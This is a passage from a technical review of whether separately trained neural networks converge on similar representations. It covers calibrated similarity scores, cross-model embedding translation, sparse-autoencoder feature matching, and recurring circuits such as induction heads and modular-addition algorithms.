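Gröger and colleagues measure the baseline directly instead of relying on a formula. To compare a vision model with a language model, they shuffle the captions so that each picture is paired with a random one. This leaves each model's own representation intact but destroys any relationship between the two. They repeat the shuffle a few hundred times, recompute the score each time, and find the threshold t that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. If the original score s is below t, the calibrated score is 0. Otherwise, it is (s − t)/(1 − t).

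For example, a pair of small models with a score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50 gets a calibrated score of 0.20. A pair of large models with a score of 0.84 and a threshold of 0.80 also gets 0.20, so the apparent growth with model size disappears. When the original score is the highest among many layer pairs, Gröger and colleagues also take the highest score in every shuffle, which corrects for depth as well as width.

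A later study repeated the 2024 comparison of vision and language models with 204 model pairs. For each similarity measure, it calculated the correlation between the language model's capability and the pair's score.

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | All inner products | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | The same, with a built-in correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
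| Procrustes | Positions after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 10 | Which items are closest | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 100 | Which items are fairly close | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The global measures lose much of their trend, while the nearest-neighbour scores keep nearly all of theirs. Gröger and colleagues found the same contrast between language models and models trained on video. Still, a correlation of 0.45 is not negligible, and all 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on the global measures too. Vision and language models therefore share some of their overall layout, which is enough for Premise 1. The evidence that stronger models share more of it, as Premise 2 requires, is now much weaker.

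The agreement on neighbours doesn't extend to how close the neighbours are. When Gröger and colleagues used a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close pairs, the raw scores were near 1 but fell to about zero after calibration.

They therefore propose the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhood relationships. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because two models with the same overall layout must have the same neighbours, but the reverse isn't true. In the earlier example, the car and the bus moved away from the animals without changing any neighbour list. Because Huh and colleagues relied mainly on nearest neighbours, the correction hardly affects their main results. But their theory predicts more than those results show, since it says that idealised networks will learn the same kernel.

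The loss of the global trend is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that calibrating a maximum over layers can remove a trend, and conclude that global convergence remains an open question. The figures for unbiased CKA make this objection plausible. That measure already corrects for most of the effect of width, yet its correlation with capability fell from 0.65 to about zero after calibration, so most of the drop probably comes from the correction for depth. The correlations alone are not enough to tell whether the search over layers had created the trend or the correction removed a real one.

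### Relations and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the contrast between local and global measures combines two differences. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. Either difference could explain why the nearest-neighbour score keeps its trend and CKA loses it.

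To separate them, You and colleagues built a global measure that doesn't compare distances. For each model, they find the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items, directly or through other items. The score is the fraction of links that two models' trees share. In the six-item example, model A's tree links dog to wolf, wolf to cat, cat to jellyfish, jellyfish to car, and car to bus. Model B's tree links jellyfish to wolf, wolf to dog, dog to cat, cat to car, and car to bus. Two of the five links match, so the score is 0.4.

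With the same calibration and the same kinds of vision and language models, all 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on this spanning-tree measure, and scores generally rose with model size. You et al. conclude that convergence is not just local. But their measure may be less global than it sounds, because the tree always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour, and these links make up more than half of any tree. This may be why the spanning-tree scores followed the nearest-neighbour scores so closely, with a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. acknowledge that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

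Their results on distance are more informative. After putting both models' distances on a common scale, they weighted each shared link by how well the two models agree on its length. A tolerance, τ, sets how strict the test is. A link gets the full weight of 1 if the lengths are equal. The table shows the weight of a link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other, and the percentage of the original score that remained on average.

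| Tolerance τ | Weight of a link with a 10% difference | Nearest-neighbour score remaining | Spanning-tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | Less than 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

As the tolerance shrank, the trend with model size flattened for both measures. This is stronger evidence than the drop in scores, which any stricter test would produce. Larger models agree more about which items go together, but there is much less evidence that they agree more about how far apart those items are. The local (nearest-neighbour) and global (spanning-tree) scores behaved alike until the test became very strict. At a tolerance of 0.0001, about 90% of the pairs were still significantly above chance on the nearest-neighbour measure, but only 40% were on the spanning-tree measure.

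### What counts as the same representation

These disputes are partly about what it means for two representations to be the same. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that nobody can say whether the Platonic hypothesis is true until its supporters specify which transformations they permit. A transformation is permitted if it changes only the description of a representation, as converting metres to feet changes only the description of a length.

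Rescaling the neuron in the previous section raised the cosine similarity between the network's representations of a dog and a wolf but left its output unchanged. The network's representations before and after rescaling count as the same if the comparison allows any reversible linear map, but as different if it allows only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling.

The convergence hypothesis is uninteresting if the test for it is too loose or too strict. If a test allows any reversible linear map and the models have at least as many neurons as there are test inputs, some map will almost always carry one model's vectors exactly onto the other's, whatever the models learned. If a test forbids scaling and requires distances to match exactly, models with different widths and training objectives will generally fail. CKA and the nearest-neighbour score fall between these extremes, since both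 ignore rotation and uniform scaling. Yao and colleagues criticize researchers for letting the choice of measure determine which differences between models matter, when the hypothesis should determine this first. They add that the result also depends on the test inputs, because two models can agree on one set of inputs and differ on another.

This is a good objection to the claim that models are approaching one particular endpoint, because without a rule for what counts as the same, nobody could tell whether they had reached it. The objection is weaker against Premise 2, because the nearest-neighbour score defines what counts as agreement, so a rise in neighbour agreement is a definite finding. But the objection does mean that this finding can't be reported as convergence in general.

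### Using one model's representation in another

A more practical test is whether a representation from one model works in another. Similarity scores can be a poor guide to this. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared small language models that differed only in their random starting points. Their SAE features matched at 98% on a standard similarity measure, yet one model's dictionary did not work on another model until McCann applied a rotation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related philosophical argument that similarity may be spurious correlation without a further criterion for what a representation is about, and it recommends tests based on tasks.

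In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to translate between text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector for purposes such as search. A translator usually learns from pairs of vectors that two models give to the same passage. Theirs learned without pairs, from one model's vectors for a million passages and the other's vectors for a million different passages, so it could use only the shapes of the two clouds of vectors. If the clouds have the same distinctive shape, there is only one good way to lay one over the other.

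The translator, vec2vec, maps both models' vectors into a shared space and back out. During training, other networks learn to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and vec2vec learns to produce translations that they misclassify as real. This alone could produce realistic vectors with the wrong meanings, so the training also penalises changes to a vector after a round trip between the models and changes to the inner products between passages' vectors after translation.

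Jha and colleagues tested each translation against 8,192 candidates and counted how often the correct one was closest. The success rate was between 82% and 100% across 20 directed pairs of models. Six pairs are weak evidence, because the models shared a base network (BERT) and their vectors matched at least 99% of the time without translation. In the other 14 pairs, the untranslated vectors almost never matched, but translation still succeeded at least 82% of the time. This is strong evidence for Premise 1 among text models with similar training objectives.

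The result depends on the kind of text. The training passages came from Wikipedia and a collection of search questions. On medical records, the success rate for translating vectors from a model called Granite to one called GTE fell from 95% to 8%, and from GTR to E5 it fell from 84% to 1%. The average cosine between translated and correct vectors hardly changed, at 0.85 for the first pair and 0.82 for the second, so a researcher who looked only at the cosine would have missed the failure. The success rate may have fallen because medical records resemble one another, which makes them hard to tell apart.

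Jha and colleagues compared vectors but did not test whether a language model could use them. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with factual recall in *Plato's Key*. A language model that receives the words "The capital of Germany is" should continue with "Berlin". Cheng and colleagues replaced the model's activation vector for "Germany" with a converted vector for "France" from a second model. If the first model then answers "Paris", it has used the second model's representation of France to look up a fact in its own weights.

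The conversion is very simple. If z is the donor's vector, the recipient gets

μ_B + sR(z − μ_A),

where μ_A and μ_B are the average vectors of the donor and the recipient, R is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) and s is a single number that adjusts the scale. Cheng and colleagues found R and s by matching the two models' vectors for fewer than 5,000 facts, and tested the conversion on other subjects. They used 12 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, and only facts that both models in a pair could recall.

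Swapping in converted vectors had a median success rate of 41% across 20 pairs of models, with a range from 34% to 46%. The right baseline is the same swap using the recipient model's own vector for "France", which also often fails. Its median success rate was 55%, so the converted vectors worked about three-quarters as often. Random rotations and other controls never exceeded 2.2%.

This is stronger evidence than the stitching experiments because the conversion is simpler. A stitching layer trained to get the right answers may find its own way to produce them, but a rotation and a scale can only turn and resize the donor's layout. More flexible conversions rarely did better. Ridge regression, which can stretch each direction differently, beat the rotation in one pair and lost to it in eleven. Converting through a third model, with two rotations in a row, kept a median of 99% of the accuracy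 of a direct conversion. That is what one would expect if the models share a common layout, and it is harder to explain if each pair matches for a different reason.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) gives similar results for individual words. It tested 56 directed pairs of language models from different families. In late layers, a rotated vector from one model matched the right word in the other, out of 2,500 candidates, about 97% to 99.5% of the time.

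If a rotation works this well, the angles between vectors must be roughly the same in both models, and angles are part of the overall layout. This is compatible with the calibration results, which compared language models with models of images or video. Language models take the same kind of input and are trained on similar text with largely the same objective, so it is not surprising that they have more in common with each other. Cheng and colleagues also tested only one skill, recalling capital cities. That skill depends on a link between two names that any large collection of text will contain many times, and models that agree on it could still reason quite differently.

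### What Premises 1 and 2 can claim

Premise 1, that separately trained models learn similar representations, holds up well, but the degree of similarity depends on the models. Vision and language models place the same inputs close together far more often than chance, though most of an input's nearest neighbours differ between them. Language models' representations are more similar to one another. For at least some words and facts, one model's vectors work in another after being rotated and rescaled.

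Premise 2, that similarity grows with capability, needs narrowing. In the vision and language models tested so far, agreement about which inputs are neighbours rises with capability, and neither width nor depth explains the rise. There is little evidence that agreement about distances rises in the same way, and researchers dispute whether overall layout becomes more similar.

The tests of use do not fill this gap, because they were not designed to measure growth. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a larger donor had no obvious advantage. With the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model as recipient, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma donor succeeded 35% of the time and a 2-billion-parameter Granite donor 38%.

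The distinction between neighbours and layout matters for interpreting models. Suppose a researcher has found the direction that represents lying in one model and wants to find the corresponding direction in a stronger one. Knowing that both models group the same sentences together would suggest which examples to look at but would not identify the direction. Identifying it requires the layouts to match at least roughly. The best evidence that they do comes from language models trained on human writing.

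## Features that recur across models

Two models' representations can have the same overall layout and still be divided into different features, much as two maps of one city can use different grids. Researchers' labels for single features carry over from one model to another only if the same features recur.

In 2020, Olah and colleagues claimed, "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." If the strongest version of this claim is true, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look up each feature they met in a new model. If only a weaker version is true, some lessons would transfer, but researchers would have to learn others from scratch for each model. Olah and colleagues presented the claim as speculation. They compared their three claims about neural networks with the three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which was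 badly wrong.

They also called their evidence anecdotal. They had seen a couple of simple features, such as curve detectors, in several image models with different designs, including some trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. They suspected universality was true but could not tell whether these features were typical.

Better evidence would show that the features are the same and not just correlated. A detector for fur texture and a detector for a dog's body are active on many of the same photographs, but only the fur detector would be active on a photograph of a fur coat. Olah and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to establish what a feature does in one model and then show that it also forms in others.

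### Matching single neurons

The simplest way to look for recurring features is to compare neurons. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks similar to AlexNet on ImageNet from different random starting weights. All four classified about 59% of test pictures correctly. The researchers paired each neuron in one network with the neuron in another whose activations correlated most closely with its own over the same pictures. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst had correlations near 0.3, so some features form reliably, while others seem to form in only one network.

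They also found that groups of neurons can match even when the individual neurons do not. One network might use six neurons to represent human faces and another might use five. At least one of the six would have no counterpart of its own, but both groups could still cover the same subspace, a slice of the activation space with fewer dimensions, like a plane in a room.

In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues compared eight image models with different designs and training objectives. They used an image-generating model to produce 1,600 images, gave these to the other models, and recorded where in each image every neuron was active. Two neurons matched if each was among the other's five most correlated neurons. Merging near-duplicates typically left about 50 shared concepts. The method uses no labels, and it found outlines and shading as well as objects. *Neuron Populations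 Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives examples of such matching neurons in language models with about 350 million to 14 billion parameters.

Dravid and colleagues suggest that the shared concepts are "inherently embedded in the natural world", but six of their eight models were trained on ImageNet. For the ImageNet category "tench", a freshwater fish, the shared concepts include a person's head, hand and shirt as well as the fish. Many of the tench photographs show an angler holding the catch, so in this case the overlap comes partly from how people photograph fish.

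Single neurons rarely match across language models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models with the same design and training data but different random seeds, which determine a model's starting weights. The shared design and data should make matches more likely. The researchers measured each neuron's activations on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and found its best match in each of the other models.

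To get a baseline, they then repeated the search after randomly rotating the other model's layer, which replaces its neurons with arbitrary mixtures of neurons. A neuron counted as universal if its correlation with its real matches exceeded its correlation with the baseline matches by more than 0.5 on average. In one GPT-2 medium model, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) were universal, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Most universal neurons had clear meanings. For example, one is active when the previous token contains a comma, and another in medical text.

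These percentages depend heavily on the cut-off. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared GPT-2 small models in pairs and found that 5.7% of neurons passed at a cut-off of 0.5, 11.3% at 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.6. They also found that universal neurons form early in training and that more than 80% remain universal at later stages. Switching off universal neurons changed the models' predictions much more than switching off other neurons did.

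### Matching SAE features across models

If models store features in superposition, two models could have the same features but few matching neurons, because each could mix the features into its neurons differently. Researchers therefore also compare the features that SAEs extract.

When two SAEs are trained on the same model, their features are directions in the same space, so researchers can compare them by cosine similarity. Two different models have different spaces, often with different numbers of dimensions, so researchers instead run both models on the same text and pair features that are active on the same tokens.

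In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired features in this way and tested whether the paired features are arranged similarly in both models. They used two scores, SVCCA and RSA. SVCCA takes the main directions in each set of features and measures how well linear maps can make the two sets agree. RSA measures the distance between every two features in each model and checks whether these distances fall in a similar order in both models.

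Lan and colleagues compared features from a pair of middle layers in Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The SVCCA score was 0.70, versus 0.009 when they paired features at random, and the RSA score was 0.195, versus 0.0004. Both scores are well above chance, but the RSA score is low. SVCCA allows for stretching and RSA depends on distances, so the gap fits the earlier evidence that models are less alike in the distances between things than in which things they group together.

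Features for some topics matched especially well. In two small Pythia models, 24 pairs of features related to emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. However, country features in two Gemma models did not differ significantly from shuffled ones. All these scores leave out most features, because typically only about 20% of the pairs passed Lan and colleagues' filters.

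### Two dictionaries for one model

SAEs don't always find the same features in the same model, which makes partial matches between models harder to interpret. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of the language model Pythia 160M. They used the same data in the same order and varied only the random starting weights.

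An SAE has two vectors for each feature. The encoder vector detects the feature in the model's activations, and the decoder vector adds it back when the SAE rebuilds them. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity, using the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors separately. They counted a pair as shared if both methods matched the same two features, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. For larger SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Training more of the smaller SAEs slowly increased the share of features with a counterpart, but with nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

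Many unshared features look meaningful. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An automatic label predicted its activity well, scoring 0.87 out of 1, but its cosine similarity with the feature it was paired with in the other SAE was only about 0.10. Anyone who trained only the second SAE could have missed this feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up a model's activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

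Overlap also depends on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an older design that penalises large activations than with the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of features active. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found the same pattern in GPT-2. With about 62 features active at a time, almost none of the older design's features were unstable, but it explained 83% of the variance in the model's activations. A TopK SAE with 64 active features explained 89%, but about 10% of its features were unstable.

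### Different features in a shared subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues measured stability by training 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counting how often each feature reappeared. About half the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. The unstable ones reappeared in at most 5%.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even when they removed four unstable features for each stable one. The unstable features were also more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic labels but in only 11% of the labels for stable features.

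Unstable features may still reflect something the runs share. Lan and colleagues point to earlier work that found features for the months arranged in a circle in several language models. Suppose an SAE has only three features to describe that circle. In one run they might point toward January, May and September, and in another toward March, July and November. Every feature in one run is then at least 60 degrees from every feature in the other. Their cosine similarity is at most 0.5, so none of them match, although both sets describe the circle equally well.

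Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2, where the subspace of one run's unstable features also approximated the unstable features of other runs well. They then created artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. This explanation fits Li and colleagues' 2015 finding that networks shared subspaces but spanned them with different neurons.

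The experiment shows that this mechanism can make features unstable, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove the mechanism explains every unstable feature in a real model. The shared subspace in GPT-2 is also large, with an effective size of about 60% of the layer's dimensions, which makes it a much weaker result than a shared circle.

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) report that features with many close neighbours recurred more often across runs than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region should leave more freedom in where to put each feature. They suggest that crowded regions represent important concepts that every run has to cover. Using crowding and five other statistics from a single run, a simple classifier scored a stable feature above an unstable one 87%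 of the time. Researchers may therefore be able to identify many of the stable features without training dozens of SAEs.

More data helps only up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference's rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Even the SAE trained on 5 million tokens rebuilt the model's activations almost as well as the reference, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the features are reproducible.

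Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same features under certain conditions. One condition is that the best dictionary is unique, apart from the order of its entries. The months example doesn't meet this condition, because a rotated set of three arrows can describe the circle just as well, and no amount of data would determine which set is right.

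### Do the models differ, or only the dictionaries?

When two SAEs trained on the same model find different features, the difference must come from the SAEs. The choice of settings alone can greatly change how many features are stable. Lim and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia 70M with different numbers of features active at a time. With 64 active, 64% of features were stable across three runs. With 128 active, 56% were stable, and with 256 active, only 3%. Most features in the SAEs with 256 active were almost never active, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

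Even if two models had exactly the same features, SAEs trained separately on them would still disagree about many of those features. With Paulo and Belrose's settings, the expected overlap would be about 30% to 42%. A low match between models is therefore weak evidence against Premise 1. But it isn't evidence for the premise either, since the same noise could hide real differences.

There may also be no single correct list of features for an SAE to find. This is a mild problem for Premise 1, because models could still share subspaces, but a more serious one for Premise 3, because people usually label individual directions. For example, the label "around January" fits a feature in one dictionary of months but no feature in the other.

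### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can train one dictionary for several models, so they don't have to match features between models afterwards. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* did this for image models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did it for four language models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, each with about a billion parameters.

1. All four models process the same text. They split it into tokens differently, so a program finds the points at which all four have covered the same characters and records each model's activation vector there.
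2. Each model's own encoder converts its vector into a score for every entry in the shared dictionary.
3. The program puts the four sets of scores on a common scale, adds them, and keeps the 128 entries with the highest totals. Half the time, it instead uses the scores of one randomly chosen model, so that each model can later work with the dictionary on its own.
4. Each model's own decoder rebuilds that model's vector, both from its own scores and from the scores of each other model. Training reduces the errors in all these reconstructions.

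The shared dictionary explained 80% of the variance in the models' activations on average, compared with 83% for separate SAEs. It also explained 75% of the variance in one model's activations from another model's scores. These are good results, but some of this agreement comes from training, which explicitly rewards it.

Adding a new model to the finished dictionary is a better test. Ognev and colleagues kept the existing models' encoders and decoders fixed and trained an encoder and a decoder only for the new one. When they left out each of the original four models in turn and added it later, the dictionary explained about 98% as much variance as a separate SAE. For Qwen3.5-2B, which has a substantially different design, it explained 97% as much.

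The entries were active in similar places in the old and new models, with a typical correlation of about 0.78, the same as among models trained together. This is stronger evidence than good reconstruction, which alone would prove little because the new decoder can assign any direction to each entry.

Simpler ways to reuse an existing dictionary worked less well. Ognev and colleagues tried linearly mapping the new model's activations to those of a model already in the dictionary, but this explained only 67% to 69% as much variance as a separate SAE. Training a new decoder without a new encoder explained 80% to 88% as much.

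Labels also transferred, but few entries had good ones. Ognev and colleagues gave each entry one automatic label and tested it on all four models. About 11% of the tests reached 0.9 out of 1, the threshold for a clear label. Separate SAEs did no better, at 4% to 10%. Labels that were clear for at least one model had an average clarity of 0.85 across all four. But these labels scored only 0.40 on purity, a measure that falls when an entry is also active on text that the label does not describe. Many of them would therefore not predict when the entry is active, which a label must do for a model to be readable.

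A label may also describe when an entry is active but not what the model does with it. Ognev and colleagues scored how strongly each labelled entry responds to its concept and how strongly it affects the model's output. Both scores had a correlation of only about 0.5 between models. An auditor could therefore recognise a concept in a new model and still be wrong about its role there.

### Reading a strong model through a weaker one

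With these methods, researchers might study a weaker model thoroughly and then use its labelled features to read a stronger one. The SharedSAE experiments don't test this, because all the models are small and similar in size. Lan and colleagues' comparison of Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters comes closer to a test, and it suggests that at least some groups of features would carry over. The experiment in *Plato's Key*, where rotated vectors carried facts between models of different sizes, also suggests this.

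The strategy seems less likely to work for a concept that the weaker model lacks. Suppose the stronger model represents a dog as (4, 3, 2), and the third number records an early sign of illness that the weaker model doesn't represent. If the shared dictionary covers only the first two numbers, it rebuilds the vector as (4, 3, 0), which is still correctly labeled "dog" but no longer includes the sign of illness.

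The missing part would be hard to notice. The first two numbers account for 25/29 of the vector's squared length, or 86%, which leaves 14% unexplained. In Ognev and colleagues' experiments, separate SAEs left 13% to 19% of the variance unexplained anyway.

The loss of a rare concept would be even harder to detect. If the concept were active on one token in 10,000 and accounted for a tenth of the variance there, losing it would lower the total explained variance by about 0.001 percentage points. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that their averages give little weight to rare tokens. The new encoder might also assign the unfamiliar concept to an existing entry that is active in similar contexts, in which case a researcher would see a familiar but incorrect label.

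Researchers could instead train several SAEs on the stronger model alone, keep the features that recur across runs, and set aside those that the weaker model shares. The remaining features would be candidates for concepts that only the stronger model has. Training a single SAE would be less reliable, because many of the features without a counterpart in the weaker model would be accidents of the SAE's random seed. Comparison with the weaker model could help researchers find the candidates, but the weaker model's labels would not explain what they mean.

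### Which features researchers notice

Researchers' preference for concepts they recognise also affects which features they find in more than one model. A researcher who finds a curve detector in one model may look for one in the next, but few would look again for a feature they could not interpret.

Filtering can have the same effect. Lan and colleagues removed pairs of features that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or end-of-text markers. They also removed pairs with no keyword in common among the tokens that activated them most, which they regarded as probable bad matches. Removing the "non-concept" pairs raised the similarity scores significantly. This is a reasonable way to find good matches, but the resulting scores mostly describe features associated with recognisable words. Ognev and colleagues also searched for shared entries starting from 13 families of concepts from earlier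 interpretability research, so that search could not have found a concept nobody had thought of.

A convincing automatic label is not enough to show that a feature reflects something the model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Some of the resulting features still got labels with high scores, although very few were stable from run to run.

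A fairer test is to select shared features without regard to meaning, then check whether people can describe them. Dravid and colleagues did this for image models, and Gurnee and colleagues for GPT-2. Many of the features they found had recognisable meanings. However, both methods match single neurons, so they can miss features that a model spreads over many neurons, and those may be harder to read.

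## Circuits and algorithms that recur, and those that do not

A model's features are like the variables in a computer program, and two programs can use the same variables but take different steps. To add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, one program might add them one at a time, and another might multiply 100 by 101 and halve the result. Both start from 100 and end with 5,050, so comparing those two values would not reveal the difference in method.

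Models could share most of their features and still compute with them differently. An auditor who has traced how one model uses its representation of a lie can reuse that work only if the next model uses its own representation in a similar way.

### The induction head

The best-known recurring circuit lets a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If a story introduces a sailor named Mira Fox and "Mira" appears again many sentences later, the model can predict "Fox" even if the name never occurred in its training data. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, this ability depends mainly on two attention heads, which are components that copy information from earlier words to the current one.

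1. At the first "Fox", a previous-token head copies information from one word back. The vector for "Fox" now also records that "Mira" came before it.
2. At the second "Mira", the induction head compares "Mira" with these records and finds the match at "Fox".
3. The induction head copies "Fox" from that position, which makes "Fox" more likely as the next word.

These steps work for any pair of words, including random ones, and researchers have found the circuit in many transformers. But all transformers are built from attention heads, so the circuit might recur only because they share this design. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) tested this with Mamba, a type of language model that has no attention heads. Mamba reads a text in order and keeps a running summary, called its state. Each layer also has a convolution, which mixes each word with the few words before it.

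Wang and colleagues compared a 130-million-parameter Mamba with Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same text. To find Mamba's circuit, they replaced selected activations with those from a slightly different text (in the example, one with another surname) and measured how much the prediction of "Fox" weakened. The state in layer 17 of 24 mattered most. The convolution in that layer combines "Mira" and "Fox" and writes the pair into the state, and the model retrieves it at the second "Mira". So both models link each word to the one before it, store the link, and look it up when the first word appears again. But Mamba stores the pair one word late, at the word after "Fox", and Wang and colleagues could not explain why.

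This is good evidence that the algorithm does not depend on attention heads. However, Wang and colleagues judged by inspection that the two circuits were the same, without a numerical measure of similarity. The models also learned from the same text, so the comparison does not show whether a model trained on something else would develop the circuit. Names and phrases repeat in almost any text, so learning some form of copying helps any model predict it.

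### Adding on a clock face

Modular addition is the most closely studied test of whether networks find the same algorithm, because researchers can write down possible algorithms and check networks against them. Sums wrap around as on a clock, where 3 hours after 10 is 1. The network receives two numbers as arbitrary symbols, with nothing to show that 4 comes after 3, and learns from examples to output their sum. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), studies have repeatedly found that networks arrange the numbers in a circle.

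*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to add with such a circle. On a 12-hour clock, each number n becomes the point (cos 30n°, sin 30n°), so 10 is at 300 degrees, or (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90 degrees, or (0, 1).

The Clock algorithm adds the angles. To get the new point from the old ones, the network can use the standard formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum:

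- cosine: 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87
- sine: (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30 degrees, which is the number 1.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead, which gives a midpoint inside the circle.

| Numbers | Sum on the clock | Angle of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | 1 | 195° | 0.97 |
| 11 and 2 | 1 | 15° | 0.71 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 15° | 0.26 |
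| 6 and 8 | 2 | 210° | 0.87 |
| 10 and 4 | 2 | none | 0 |

The angles 15° and 195° are opposite ends of one line through the centre, and every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on that line. Each of the other sums has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line nearest the midpoint. The method is weak when the midpoint is close to the centre, and it fails for numbers directly opposite each other on the clock, such as 10 and 4.

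Clock multiplies a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other, which attention can do, while Pizza needs only sums and absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers on a 59-hour clock and varied how much of the attention mechanism each could use. Networks with little attention mostly appeared to use Pizza and those with more appeared to use Clock, with a sharp switch between them. In one network without working attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the outputs and the Clock formula about 75%. That network compensated for the sums Pizza handles poorly by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, getting 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three.

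If this is correct, networks that represent numbers in the same way use different algorithms on them, and a small design change determines which one. But Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute the finding in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They examined hundreds of trained networks, as well as two that Zhong and colleagues had released as examples of Clock and Pizza. When they studied whole groups of neurons together, they found the same pattern in both types, a filled disc of midpoints like the one Pizza uses. They conclude that Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in ordinary training.

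They also found a design that produces a torus (the surface of a doughnut), which keeps the two numbers' positions separate instead of averaging them. They count this as the same kind of solution because the disc is a flattened projection of the torus. This grouping is reasonable, but it makes universality easier to satisfy. As with representations, whether two algorithms are the same depends on which differences the comparison ignores.

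*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds a common algorithm at a more abstract level. In both supposed types, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and together the groups identify one number. On a 12-hour clock, one group might narrow the sum to 1, 4, 7 or 10 and another to 1, 5 or 9, which leaves only 1.

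All these analyses work best on networks that people can make sense of. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, passed their strict test for circular layouts. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks' algorithms for later study. Some of these may be mixtures of circles that the test could not separate. Still, the circle may be seen as a universal solution partly because of which networks researchers chose to explain.

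### One family of algorithms, different members

Networks can also differ while using the same algorithm. On the 12-hour clock, each step from one number to the next could turn the point by 150 degrees instead of 30. Then 10 is at 60 degrees and 3 is at 90, and their angles add up to 150, which is again the position of 1. A network with 30-degree steps and one with 150-degree steps both add by rotation, but they place different numbers next to each other.

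Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied this kind of variation in a broader set of tasks, including modular addition and combining two reorderings of a list. They describe one algorithm for all the tasks. The network stores each item as a matrix (a grid of numbers that stands for a transformation), multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations. The networks they trained on seven tasks, with two network designs and four random seeds for each, all fit this description.

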